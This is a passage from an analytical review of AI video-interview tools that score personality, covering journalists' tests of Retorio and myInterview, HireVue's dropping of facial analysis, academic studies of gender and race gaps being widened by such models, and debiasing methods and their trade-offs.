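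The neuroscientist Lisa Feldman Barrett led a team of four senior scientists that assessed more than 1,000 research papers on faces and emotion. The team found that software had become good at detecting facial movements but remained poor at inferring what they mean. Barrett told Harwell that people scowl when they are angry, but also when they are concentrating or confused, or when they have gas. A system that treats a scowl as a sign of bad temper would wrongly mark down an applicant who was thinking hard about the question. People also show emotion differently across cultures, so such mistakes may affect some groups more than others.

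Larsen replied that most AI researchers have "a limited understanding" of the psychology of how people behave at work. He also argued that human recruiters reject people for their looks, their shoes or an untucked shirt, and that algorithms remove most of that.

Barrett's argument is strong against any product that claims to detect emotions, but less decisive against a model trained on job performance. Such a model can work without identifying why someone is scowling, as long as scowling in the interview goes with worse results at work, and a validation study could settle whether it does. Some behaviour on camera is also informative about personality. Hickman and colleagues cite earlier research in which interviewees who described themselves as agreeable made more eye contact and had friendlier facial expressions. But the shape of a face and everything around it are not behaviour, so a vendor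 that claims to measure behaviour has to show that they don't affect its scores. Journalists began to test this in 2021.

### Glasses, headscarves and bookshelves

Retorio's founders told Munich Startup, a local business site, that a short video was enough to recognise important personality traits reliably. On its website, the company offered personality profiles "irrespective of gender, age & ethnicity". Its *Template internal Employees*, a draft letter for clients to send to their staff, says the software shows applicants "through the eyes of several 1000 recruiters" and can help eliminate discrimination, sexism and racism.

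Journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk, Bavaria's public broadcaster, produced several hundred video clips to test the software. The broadcaster's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes two experiments in which each comparison changed only one thing. In one, an actress answered interview questions in different outfits, keeping her words and manner the same. In the other, video producers digitally altered recordings of a diverse group of people.

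Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable to AI* reports the direction of the main changes, though not their size in points:

| What changed | Person in the video | Change in Retorio's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses added | White actress | Less conscientious |
| Headscarf added | White actress | Much less neurotic |
| Picture darkened | Black woman | Less agreeable, more neurotic |
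| Art or a bookshelf added behind | Asian test subject | Much more conscientious, much less neurotic |

Changes to the sound made little difference, even though Retorio said that it analysed voice and speech as well as gestures and facial expressions.

The altered recordings are better evidence than the actress's performances, because she can't repeat a performance exactly. A small part of any change in her scores may come from a slightly different smile or pause. When producers add a bookshelf to an existing recording, the person's behaviour is identical in both versions, so any change in the score must come from the picture or from instability in the software. A change caused by the bookshelf is contamination of the kind described earlier, in which a score responds to something other than the trait.

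Retorio did not deny it. According to Inverse, the company answered that such factors count in the assessment "just like in a normal job interview". This fits a model that imitates recruiters' impressions, as the draft letter suggests Retorio's did. But it is hard to reconcile with the promise to eliminate discrimination, since the software was meant to correct the impressions that recruiters form from a headscarf or a dark picture. Retorio's co-founder Christoph Hohenberger later said that the product assists people and is "not an automatic filter". How much this protects applicants depends on the employer. A manager at one Danish company treated Retorio's evaluation as one of many data points, whereas Hilton's recruiters rarely looked beyond the applicants HireVue ranked highly.

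### A German encyclopedia entry and an American job

Later in 2021 the journalist Hilke Schellmann tested myInterview for a podcast, and MIT Technology Review published the results in *We tested AI interview tools. Here's what we found*. Schellmann and her colleagues posted a fake job ad for an office administrator and researcher, chose the personality traits of their ideal candidate, and picked the interview questions. Schellmann then applied and answered every question by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics.

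The software produced a personality assessment and rated her a 73% match for the job, which put her in the top half of the people the team had asked to apply. Its transcript had turned the German into meaningless English, beginning "So humidity is desk a beat-up." Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with myInterview, said the algorithm had judged her personality by her voice, not the content of her answers. Fred Oswald, a professor of organizational psychology at Rice University, responded that intonation isn't a reliable indicator of personality and that employers shouldn't use it for hiring.

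The team also tried Curious Thing, which interviewed by phone and scored qualities such as humility and resilience. It gave Schellmann 8.5 out of 9 for English when she spoke English and 6 when she read the German text. She repeated the German interview and got another 6. The company's co-founder, Han Xu, called the result "extremely valuable" and said nobody had tested the system in German before.

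MIT Technology Review gives no myInterview score for Schellmann answering properly in English, so the 73% cannot show how much the nonsense lowered her score, if at all. The test does show that the software could produce a confident-looking result without any usable answer, and that an employer who saw only the score would have had no warning.

### Why these tests don't measure a group gap

An influence on one person's score becomes a gap between groups only if it affects the groups unequally. Suppose that a bookshelf raises anyone's conscientiousness score by 0.5 standard deviations. That is a large effect for an individual: it would lift an average applicant from the middle of the ranking to about the 69th percentile. Its effect on the gap between groups A and B is

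added gap = 0.5 × (share of A with a bookshelf − share of B with a bookshelf).

If 40% of one group and 30% of the other sit in front of a bookshelf, the gap grows by only 0.05 standard deviations, and it doesn't grow if the shares are equal. The journalists didn't measure these shares or the average effect in a representative sample of applicants.

The headscarf comparison comes closest to a test of discrimination, because those who wear one for religious reasons are nearly all Muslim women. But the actress scored as less neurotic with the headscarf on, which would normally help an applicant, and results from one actress can't be generalized to Muslim women. The darkened video tested the effect of lighting. The woman in it was Black in both versions, so the change in her scores doesn't directly show how she would have compared with a white woman who behaved the same way.

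### HireVue drops facial analysis

On 12 January 2021 HireVue announced it would stop relying on facial analysis (EPIC, 2021). The company acknowledged the public outcry and said the technology "wasn't worth the concern". It continued to analyse applicants' speech, and the transcript later became the main input.

HireVue explained its decision by weighing benefits against controversy, and did not concede that its facial scores had been biased or invalid. The announcement came 14 months after EPIC's complaint, but the timing alone can't show how much the complaint contributed to the decision.

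A company could drop an input worth as much as 29% of a score and lose little accuracy, because an input's weight in a score is different from what it adds to accuracy. Suppose that a speech score correlates 0.30 with job performance, a facial score correlates 0.26, and the two correlate 0.7 with each other because lively speakers also have lively faces. The best combination of the two gives the facial score about 30% of the weight and correlates 0.31 with performance, only 0.01 more than the speech score alone.

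The same overlap limits how much the change could improve fairness. If speech carries much of the information that the face did, it can also carry some of the same differences between groups. HireVue's models could still use the voice, which gives clues to age, accent and gender.

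## 2020 and 2021: models widen gaps that were small in their labels

Academic researchers used their own models, so they could compare the scores with the labels behind them, which outsiders could not do with HireVue's models. One study used mock interviews with students, and another used rebuilt entries from the ChaLearn competition. Both found wider gaps in the predictions than in the labels.

### Gender gaps in 511 student interviews

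The student study, by Booth and colleagues, was described earlier as an example of a scoring system. It used six questions, trained raters and a random forest. The students saw the questions in random order and had a few minutes to prepare each answer. The raters scored each student's full set of answers for the Big Five, perceived intelligence and hireability. About 62% of the students were women and 37% were men. The researchers left the four non-binary students out of the comparison because there were too few to analyse.

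The random forest never received anyone's gender as an input. Computer scientists call this approach "fairness through unawareness".

| Trait | Correlation of predictions with labels: all / women / men | d in labels | d in predictions | Impact ratio, labels | Impact ratio, predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.34 / 0.37 / 0.27 | −0.13 | −0.39 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.33 / 0.34 / 0.23 | −0.34 | −0.61 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
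| Extraversion | 0.47 / 0.42 / 0.54 | −0.09 | −0.49 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| Agreeableness | 0.03 / 0.01 / 0.08 | −0.13 | −0.22 | 0.77 | 0.48 |
| Emotional stability | 0.31 / 0.28 / 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

Women scored higher (a negative d) on every trait except emotional stability. The impact ratios assume that an employer selects the top 10%.

All five gaps were larger in the model's predictions than in the raters' labels. The gap between men and women in extraversion grew the most, from 0.09 to 0.49. The hireability gap grew from 0.11 to 0.37. An employer who picked the top 10% by the raters' hireability scores would have taken equal shares of women and men, but picking by the model's scores gave an impact ratio of 0.70, which fails the four-fifths rule.

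The top 10% is about 51 students. For extraversion, the published ratios correspond to roughly 34 women and 17 men when selection uses the raters' scores, and 42 women and 9 men when it uses the model's. For conscientiousness, the number of men falls from about 9 to about 4, so the ratio of 0.14 depends on very few people. If the scores followed normal curves, a gap of 0.61 would put about 8 men in the top group and give a ratio of 0.32, still far below four fifths.

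Sampling error also affects the gaps. With about 317 women and 189 men, a measured d has a standard error of about 0.09, so the label gaps for openness, extraversion and agreeableness could all be zero in a larger population. Booth and colleagues regard the differences in accuracy between men and women as suspicious, particularly for extraversion (0.54 for men, 0.42 for women) and conscientiousness (0.23 for men, 0.34 for women), but in a sample of this size both differences could be due to chance.

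The agreeableness model's predictions were practically unrelated to how agreeable the raters found people, yet it scored women 0.22 standard deviations higher than men. Booth and colleagues consider the model's lack of validity a bigger problem than its bias.

### How gender gets into the score

Leaving gender out of the inputs does little if the other inputs reveal it. In their second study, of 524 similar interviews, Booth and colleagues trained separate models to predict whether a participant was a man or a woman. They measured success by the AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen woman as more likely to be a woman than a randomly chosen man. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

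| Features | AUROC for gender |
|---|---|
| Words | 0.73 |
| Face and body movement | 0.79 |
| Voice | 0.99 |
| All combined | 0.98 |

The voice result is unsurprising because the features include pitch, and the result for words reflects known differences in how men and women use language.

As with the ChaLearn labels, recognising gender makes a model more accurate whenever the labels differ between men and women. Men's ratings for emotional stability were 0.36 standard deviations higher than women's, so a model using only each student's gender would reach a correlation of about 0.17 with the ratings. The actual model, which used thousands of features, reached 0.31 overall but only 0.28 among women and 0.21 among men. Part of its overall accuracy evidently came from distinguishing men from women, which doesn't help compare the emotional stability of two people of the same gender.

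Computer scientists use the term bias amplification for a trained model that shows more bias than its training data. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024), a survey of the field, traces the term to a 2017 paper by Zhao and colleagues on recognising situations in images. In a controlled study, *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) found amplification mainly where a model could recognise a person's group more easily than the thing it was supposed to predict. Video interviews fit that description well, because gender is almost fully recoverable from the recording, while the best of the five trait models reached a correlation of 0.47.

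### Why a narrower spread makes a gap larger

A model can reproduce a gap by recognising gender. Its predictions also vary less than the labels, which can widen the standardized gap, but only up to a limit.

Suppose that a model is well calibrated, meaning that the people to whom it gives a score of 5 have an average label of 5, and likewise for every other score. The covariance of predictions and labels then equals the variance of the predictions. Dividing both by the two standard deviations gives

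r = standard deviation of predictions / standard deviation of labels,

where r is the correlation between predictions and labels. A model with a correlation of 0.34 therefore spreads people out about a third as widely as the raters did. If it also recognises gender well enough to keep the average difference between men and women at its full size in points, then

d in predictions = raw gap / (r × standard deviation of labels) = d in labels / r.

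If the raw gap doesn't grow, this is roughly the most that the narrower spread can widen the standardized gap. Booth and colleagues did not calculate this limit for their models, so the figures below come from dividing the published label gaps by the published correlations, ignoring signs.

| Trait | d in labels | Correlation r | Limit, d / r | d in predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
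| Conscientiousness | 0.34 | 0.33 | 1.03 | 0.61 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| Emotional stability | 0.36 | 0.31 | 1.16 | 0.66 |

Agreeableness is missing because dividing by a correlation of 0.03 gives no useful limit. For openness, the limit matches the gap almost exactly, so the narrower spread could account for all of the increase. It could also account for the increases in conscientiousness and emotional stability, where the gaps stayed well under their limits. For those two traits, the gap in points probably shrank, but the differences between individuals shrank more.

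The less accurate a model is, the more it can widen a gap in its labels. In the second study, Booth and colleagues matched men and women so that their average hireability ratings differed by no more than a twentieth of a standard deviation. The model that used only the face and body had a correlation of 0.16 with the ratings, so it could have widened that difference to about 0.31 standard deviations. At a 10% selection rate, this would give an impact ratio of about 0.58, close to the average of 0.52 they observed.

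The narrower spread has this effect only because the features carry information about gender. If a calibrated model's errors were unrelated to gender, its predictions would differ by r² points on average for each point of difference in the labels. The raw gap between men and women would be r² times the gap in the labels and the spread would be r times as wide, so d would fall to r times its value in the labels. For extraversion, d would have dropped from 0.09 to about 0.04.

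Poverty estimates from satellite images show the same shrinkage. *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data* (2025) measures it by regressing predictions on true values, and the simplest correction it discusses is to divide each prediction by the slope. This can restore the size of a difference measured in dollars or points, but it would not help a job applicant, because dividing everyone's score by the same number leaves the ranking unchanged.

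Uncertain predictions cause a similar problem in lending, where financial characteristics that predict repayment are also correlated with demographic ones. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) proves that eliminating the disparate impact of uncertainty requires over-representing the lower-scoring group among those accepted, predicting more accurately for that group than for the higher-scoring one, or both. The conscientiousness model did neither. It picked few men, who had the lower average, and ranked them less accurately than it ranked women.

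### The extra gap in extraversion

The extraversion gap far exceeded its limit, rising from 0.09 in the labels to 0.49 in the predictions. If the raw gap had not grown, the predictions would have needed less than a fifth of the labels' spread. But they covered about half the labels' range, which suggests a spread nearer half. If the model was well calibrated, its raw gap was about 0.23 standard deviations of the labels, two and a half times the gap in the labels themselves. The standard error of that increase is about 0.08, so chance may explain some of it. The gaps in hireability and perceived intelligence also exceeded their limits, but by less.

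A model trained on ratings with hardly any gender gap might add one by learning which behaviors raters reward but not how they adjust for gender. Suppose, using invented numbers, that smiling raises a person's extraversion rating, and that women smile more than men, which gains them 0.3 points on average. Suppose also that raters expect women to smile and give them 0.2 points less for it. The ratings then differ by only 0.1 points, but a model that rewards smiling without the adjustment will produce a gap of 0.3.

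The model could in principle learn the adjustment too, because gender can be detected from the voice. But each forest was trained on about 400 students, with nearly 8,000 features per student, so it could easily miss a small adjustment that depends on gender. Booth and colleagues didn't test this explanation. It would be consistent with the Swiss hotel-school interviews, in which speaking for longer was associated with a better impression only among men.

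Amplification depends on both the model's design and the data. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, 2024) describes mathematically how it arises from the interaction of the number of features, unequal group sizes, noise in the labels, the size of the model and the penalty on its complexity. The student study had unequal groups, noisy labels and far more features than people, but nobody has worked out how much each contributed.

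Booth and colleagues argue that a finished random forest cannot be a source of bias, because it always gives the same score to the same features. In their view, the bias must come from the measuring software or from decisions people made earlier. This is partly a matter of definition, since people also decided to use a random forest and give it 7,877 features. Either way, a developer can't fix the problem by correcting the labels alone.

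A later experiment with data from one organisation supports that. *Oversampling Higher-Performing Minorities During Machine Learning Model Training Reduces Adverse Impact Slightly* (2023) added real or synthetic high performers from minority groups to the training data. Models had more adverse impact when their training data did. But completely removing adverse impact from the training data reduced the models' adverse impact only slightly, and tended to make them less accurate. The results were similar for questionnaire answers and interview transcripts.

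### Two ChaLearn models, rebuilt

The other study, *Highly Accurate, But Still Discriminatory* (Köchling, Riazy and colleagues, 2020), tested existing models for gaps by race as well as gender. It rebuilt two of the top entries from the ChaLearn competition, the winner and one from the University of Rochester. The Rochester model used facial measurements, the voice and simple counts from the transcript, such as the number of filler words. Some of the original software was commercial or missing, so the copies may not be exact.

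For the interview score, conscientiousness and neuroticism, the researchers compared average predictions with average labels in each group and calculated impact ratios. They also compared false-negative rates, meaning how often a model rejected people who should have been invited according to their labels.

Women's interview scores were slightly higher than men's in the labels, and the impact ratio for men was above 0.8 in both the training and test data. It fell below 0.8 several times in the predictions. Both models widened the gap in women's favour, although they used quite different methods and the dataset has similar numbers of men and women. Men also did worst on the false-negative measure. The predicted interview scores varied less than the labels, as they did in the student study, so some of the widening may have the same cause.

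The results by ethnicity were less consistent. African-American speakers had lower labels than white speakers, and their impact ratio fell below 0.8 in the winning model's predictions. Asian speakers had higher interview labels than white speakers, but both models gave them lower interview scores on average. The Rochester model's interview predictions differed significantly from the labels for Asian speakers (effect size 0.3) and African-American speakers (effect size 0.4), but not for white speakers, who were the large majority.

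Köchling and colleagues conclude that under-representation in the training data can make a model's scores for a group unpredictable. That is plausible, but they didn't retrain the models with more Asian speakers to test it. If Asian speakers made up the same 3% of the 2,000 test clips as of the whole dataset, the result is based on about 60 clips, some of them cut from the same video. The researchers acknowledge that it could be a sampling effect. A model with little data on a group should score that group closer to the overall average, but this can't explain the result, because it would shrink the Asian speakers' lead over white speakers without reversing it.

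The description "highly accurate" also needs qualification. The study measured accuracy by squared errors, and the rebuilt models scored above 0.98. If that figure is one minus the average squared error, giving every speaker the average score would also achieve about 0.98, because the labels lie close together on a scale from 0 to 1. A model can do very well on this kind of measure even if its scores for a small group are far from their labels.

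Köchling and colleagues also looked for commercial products that resembled these models and found 29 companies. At least 15 analysed applicants' videos and 12 used deep learning. One had pre-trained its system on the ChaLearn dataset, despite ChaLearn's advice against using the data for decisions about people's lives. Most of the companies would not share their algorithms for testing.

### What students and strangers' ratings cannot settle

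These experiments show that a model can widen a gap, but not that commercial products do so by similar amounts. The 511 students had no job at stake and were mostly of similar age and education, whereas a real employer may compare a school leaver with someone who has worked for 30 years. Booth and colleagues analysed only gender, not age or race. The ChaLearn speakers were more varied but weren't being interviewed.

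The labels in both studies are perceived traits, so they can't show whether the models' wider gaps are unfair. One model put women 0.49 standard deviations ahead on extraversion, a wider gap than in the raters' scores. The most obvious explanation is that it treated men unfairly, but its gap could also be closer to the truth if the raters underrated outgoing women. The same doubt applies to conscientiousness, where the raters already favoured women by 0.34. Resolving it would take outside evidence about the students, such as questionnaires, reports from people who knew them well, or their later performance at work.

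## 2020 and 2021: first attempts to remove gender and race from the scores

A model can infer gender from pitch, word choice or facial movement, so developers have tried to remove that information from the features before training. Booth and colleagues tested two ways of doing this in their second study. The models in that study scored hireability, not the Big Five, so the results apply to personality scores only by analogy, though the features and algorithm were of the same kind.

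The 733 participants, mostly students in the later years of their degrees, answered six questions for a generic job as a manager or team leader. Trained raters judged whether they would recommend hiring each person and whether the person would perform well. The researchers matched 262 men with 262 women on their average rating, leaving out another 203 women. An employer who picked the top 10% by the raters' scores would have selected men and women at equal rates.

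### Words, voice and face compared

The figures below are averages over 100 runs. Each run split the same 524 people afresh and trained a new random forest.

| Features | Correlation with labels | AUROC for gender | Correlation for women minus men | Impact ratio, top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
| Vocal | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.87 |
| Visual | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
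| All combined | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Adding the voice, face and body to the words raised the correlation by only 0.01, while the impact ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.76.

Gender could be predicted almost perfectly from the vocal features, yet the vocal model's impact ratio was as high as the verbal model's. Information about gender doesn't create a gap by itself, and training does little to make a model use it when men and women have equal labels. The visual model's low ratio is consistent with its low accuracy because, as explained earlier, an inaccurate model can widen even a tiny gap in the labels.

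The fall from 0.87 to 0.76 is a shift of only two places out of 52, from a split of roughly 28–24 to about 30–22. Both ratios are close to the 0.82 that a lottery would average, so the fall may be due to chance. The 100 runs can't show whether it is, because they reuse the same people and so measure the randomness of training but not chance differences in who applied.

### Standardizing features within each gender

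The first remedy puts men and women on separate scales. From a woman's loudness, for example, the researchers subtracted the average loudness of women and divided the result by the standard deviation among women. They did the same for men with men's figures, and repeated this for every feature:

z = (x − average for the person's gender) / standard deviation for the person's gender.

Both genders then have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on every feature. This removed much of the gender information from the voice, lowering the AUROC from 0.99 to 0.69, and from the face and body, lowering it from 0.79 to 0.58. But it made gender easier to predict from words, raising the AUROC from 0.73 to 0.99.

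Booth and colleagues point to known differences in how men and women use language, which could explain why some gender information survived, but not why it increased. The more likely cause of the increase is that most people never use most phrases. Suppose that 10% of women and 5% of men use a certain phrase, and that the feature is 1 for those who do and 0 for everyone else. Standardizing within each gender changes the 0 to (0 − 0.10) / 0.30 = −0.33 for women and to (0 − 0.05) / 0.22 = −0.23 for men. A decision tree can then separate all the women who never use the phrase from all the men who never use it by testing whether the value is below −0.28.

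The marker did little harm in this sample, again because the labels were equal for men and women. The combined model's correlation stayed at 0.46, and its impact ratio was 0.81. But in the first study, raters scored men 0.36 standard deviations higher on emotional stability, so a forest could have used the marker to improve its predictions. Standardizing also requires the employer to know each applicant's gender when scoring, and US law bans adjusting test scores by group. Booth and colleagues advise against the method.

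### Deleting the features that reveal gender

The second remedy removes features altogether:

1. Train a random forest to predict gender from all the features.
2. Delete the ten features that contributed most to its predictions.
3. Train a new forest on the rest, record its AUROC, and repeat until nothing is left.
4. Go back to the set of features whose AUROC was closest to 0.5, and use it to train the hireability model.

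About 3,760 of the 5,653 verbal features remained, but only 8 of the 125 vocal features and, by the researchers' count, none of the 250 visual ones. (The visual model still reached a correlation of 0.07, so a few visual features must have remained in some runs.) The reduced combined model therefore relied almost entirely on the transcript.

| Features | Correlation after standardizing | Correlation after deletion | AUROC after standardizing | AUROC after deletion | Ratio after standardizing | Ratio after deletion |
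|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Vocal | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Visual | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| All combined | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.87 |

In the combined model, deleting features reduced gender recognition to about chance level (an AUROC of 0.51) and the difference in accuracy between women and men from 0.09 to zero. The impact ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.87, which is again a change of about two places out of 52. The difference in accuracy is also uncertain, with a standard error of about 0.07 for 262 people of each gender. The AUROC would probably be higher for new applicants, because the researchers chose the features using the same people they tested them on.

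Deletion reduced accuracy from 0.46 to 0.38. If scores and ratings follow normal curves, the top 10% chosen by the original model would have ratings averaging 0.81 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 0.67 after deletion.

Booth and colleagues prefer the reduced models, whether combined or verbal, because they are blind to gender and about equally accurate for men and women. But the verbal model already had a ratio of 0.87 and a correlation of 0.45 before any features were removed. Leaving out the video and voice gave the same selection rates as deleting thousands of features, with almost no loss of accuracy.

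### How much accuracy equal averages should cost

In principle, closing a score gap can be cheap. Take a well-calibrated model whose predictions contain the labels' full gap, and shift each group's predictions up or down until the two averages match. The share of variance that the model explains, R², then falls by

loss in R² = (correlation between label and group membership)².

The widest gender gap in the ChaLearn labels was for extraversion, where the correlation with gender was 0.207. Closing it would lower R² by 4.3 percentage points, and closing the gap in openness between African-American speakers and everyone else would lower it by 1 point. These losses may not be real, because if the raters were biased, a corrected score would agree less with their ratings but be closer to the truth.

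Deleting features that reveal gender reduced the squared correlation from about 0.21 to 0.14 in the matched sample. The labels in that sample had practically no gap, so equalizing the average scores should not have lowered the correlation. The loss came from the method, because deleting a feature also discards any information it may carry about hireability.

In *Whither Bias Goes, I Will Go*, Hickman, Huynh and colleagues (2024) reviewed 328 articles on algorithmic fairness and found that transforming features differently for each group can reduce bias without much loss of validity. But these methods are illegal in hiring in the United States and Europe because they treat applicants differently according to their group. Dropping the features with large group differences reduces score gaps but tends to reduce validity too. In a thesis on two commercial selection tools, Hilliard (2025) likewise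 found that computer scientists' remedies can conflict with equal-opportunity law and with good practice in psychology.

### Adversarial training

A subtler approach is to remove only the part of a feature that reveals the group. Adversarial training does this with two competing networks. One compresses the recording into a short list of numbers and predicts the personality score from it. The other, called the adversary, tries to guess the speaker's gender or race from the same list. In the usual form, the first network learns to minimise

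error in the personality score − λ × adversary's error in guessing the group.

Because of the minus sign, the first network is trained to produce numbers from which the adversary can't reliably predict an applicant's group. Developers choose λ, and a larger value hides the group more thoroughly but reduces accuracy more. The developers need to know the group of everyone in the training data, but the employer can score an applicant without knowing it.

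In *Mitigating Biases in Multimodal Personality Assessment*, Yan, Huang and Soleymani (2020) applied adversarial training to the ChaLearn clips, using the voice and face but not the words. They also tried balancing the data so that each group had similar weight in training. *MAG-BERT-ARL for Fair Automated Video Interview Assessment* (Putra, Azizah and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on interview scoring, credits this and similar work with substantially improving fairness measures. But it finds the models' performance not entirely satisfactory, mainly because the models depend on data about gender and race.

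Balancing the groups would do little to reduce the gender gap in these clips, since 45% of the speakers are already men. Balancing by race is difficult because Asian speakers appear in only about 180 of the 6,000 training clips. Cutting the white and African-American groups to the same size would leave about 540 clips. Copying the Asian speakers' clips instead would keep all the data but add no new people. Balancing also does not correct any bias in the labels.

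### Letting experts choose the features

Models usually use any feature that correlates with the labels. In *Grading video interviews with fairness considerations*, Singhania, Unnam and Aggarwal (2020) tried to restrict a model to features that could plausibly cause a good impression. They worked for Aspiring Minds, an assessment company, and scored what they call social skills (confidence, engagement and positive emotion) rather than the Big Five.

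The 810 job seekers came mainly from India, the United States and Britain, and at least five raters from a racially mixed panel of 31 judged each video. Five experts in organizational psychology marked each facial action unit and head movement as a positive sign of a given skill, a negative sign or irrelevant. For example, a raised lip corner could count towards positive emotion, but a pucker could not. The model used only the movements that the experts had marked as relevant, and it had to apply one formula to all the positive signs of a skill and another to all the negative ones. These restrictions made the model less able to fit coincidences in the data.

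The researchers compared this model with a deep neural network that was free to use any pattern it found.

| Skill | Expert-guided model, correlation with ratings | Deep network, correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Confidence | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Engagement | 0.68 | 0.66 |

The restriction did not reduce accuracy for confidence or engagement. But the experts screened only face and head movements. They did not screen the nearly 2,000 vocal features, because people can't interpret them, and the confidence score depended mostly on the voice. For positive emotion, which depended mostly on the face, the researchers chose the deep network. It was more accurate, and the expert-guided model's scores matched the engagement ratings as well as they matched the positive emotion ratings. Restricting the features to plausible causes therefore had little influence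 on two of the three final scores, confidence and positive emotion.

Singhania and colleagues found small differences between groups. How far the models over- or underestimated a group relative to its ratings differed by at most 0.18 standard deviations, for engagement by race. The typical size of the errors differed by up to 0.23, for confidence by race. Only 61 of the job seekers were African-American, so a test set of 30% would contain about 18 of them. The researchers also rejected the bottom third of candidates and reported impact ratios comfortably between 0.8 and 1.2. This test is lenient because even a sizeable gap in scores can satisfy the four-fifths rule when two thirds of applicants pass.

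### Newer methods, up to 2026

Several later methods try to do without data on gender and race. The system that Putra and colleagues built also has an adversary, but this one looks for training examples that the model predicts badly and gives them more weight:

weight of example i = 1 + n × k_i / (sum of k over all n examples),

where k_i is the adversary's output for that example. If the model does worse for some group, its members should tend to receive more weight, even though nobody has identified them. The method reduced the difference in accuracy between men and women by up to 0.11 on the Educational Testing Service interviews and raised the correlation with the labels by up to 0.17 on the ChaLearn clips. These are the best results from different datasets, and the interviews came with no record of gender, so the researchers had software guess it from one to three frames of each video.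 The weighting targets differences in accuracy, so it does nothing directly to close a gap that the labels contain.

Emerson, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) tried existing bias-reduction methods from Fairlearn, an open-source library, on 233 videos rated for the speaker's confidence. The methods improved on unadjusted models for perceived gender, race, accent and age.

For the Big Five themselves, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Multimodal Personality Understanding through Dual Causal Intervention*, borrowed a correction from causal inference. An ordinary model predicts a score y from features x, and in effect averages over the groups c to which the speaker might belong:

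P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, c) · P(c | x).

If the face and voice suggest a young white woman, the prediction leans towards the scores of young white women. The corrected version weights each group by its share of the population instead:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | x, c) · P(c).

The system then no longer uses the speaker's apparent group to decide which group's pattern counts most. A second part is meant to address influences that nobody recorded, such as mood.

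On the ChaLearn clips, the scores had a correlation of 0.738 with the labels, against 0.730 for the most accurate earlier system in the comparison. Score gaps were 17% smaller by gender, 4% smaller by race and 11% smaller by age. But the gender gap was only 5% smaller than a simpler, less accurate model's. Zhu and colleagues define the gaps as differences in average score, but the remaining age gap, 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, would then be more than twice the labels' standard deviation. The figures make more sense as differences in the share of each group above some cut-off, so the percentage reductions are safer to rely on than the gaps themselves.

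The gaps may have shrunk so little partly because the network only approximates the formula. It stores an average set of features for each combination of race, gender and age, and mixes these averages into the speaker's own features, weighting each average by its similarity to them. These weights resemble P(c | x), which the correction was supposed to replace. Zhu and colleagues switched off each part of the system in turn but reported only the effect on accuracy, so it is unclear which part reduced the gaps.

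The small reductions did not reduce accuracy, which is an improvement on deleting features. But most of each gap remains, and closing the rest would eventually lower the model's agreement with the labels.

Dropping the video barely reduced accuracy in the student interviews, but it would reduce accuracy substantially on the ChaLearn data. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, the face and scene alone reached a correlation of 0.70, the words alone reached 0.26, and the words and voice together reached 0.47. ChaLearn's raters watched 15 seconds of someone talking about any topic, while the students' raters heard six full answers to interview questions. A developer who ignores the face loses more accuracy when the people who supplied the labels relied on it more.

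## 2021 to 2024: do the scores measure personality?

If a system scores women half a standard deviation above men for extraversion, the right response depends on what the score measures. If the women are more outgoing, closing the gap would make the scores less accurate. If the gap comes from a stereotype the raters share or from the model's errors, it unfairly disadvantages men. From 2021, psychologists looked for evidence beyond the raters' labels, such as whether the scores agree with how people describe themselves, stay the same when someone repeats the interview, or predict anything outside it.

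### Trying the models on new people and new questions

Hickman and colleagues used mock interviews with 1,073 people in three samples. In one, 324 Mechanical Turk workers talked about a personal topic or their dream job. In the other two, 432 and 317 students answered different sets of interview questions. For each sample and each Big Five trait, the researchers trained one model on self-reports and another on observer ratings. They used elastic net regression, which gives each feature a weight and sets many of the weights to zero.

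They tested each model on people from its own sample who were left out of training, and then on the other two samples. The second test is closer to what happens when a vendor lets employers write their own questions. The table gives the average correlation between a model's scores and the kind of label it was trained to predict.

| Trait | Self-report models, same sample | Self-report models, other samples | Observer models, same sample | Observer models, other samples |
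|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Extraversion | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Agreeableness | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Emotional stability | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

The models trained on self-reports had almost no validity on new samples, while those trained on observer ratings kept most of their validity. For extraversion, the scores from the models trained on observer ratings agreed with the panel's average more closely than individual raters typically agreed with each other.

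The observer models may still not match how people see themselves, because raters often disagreed with the people they rated. Averaged over the three samples, observer ratings and self-reports correlated 0.33 for extraversion and 0.30 for agreeableness, but only 0.09 for conscientiousness, the trait that employers value most. A model that copied the raters' conscientiousness scores perfectly would therefore correlate only 0.09, on average, with the participants' self-reports.

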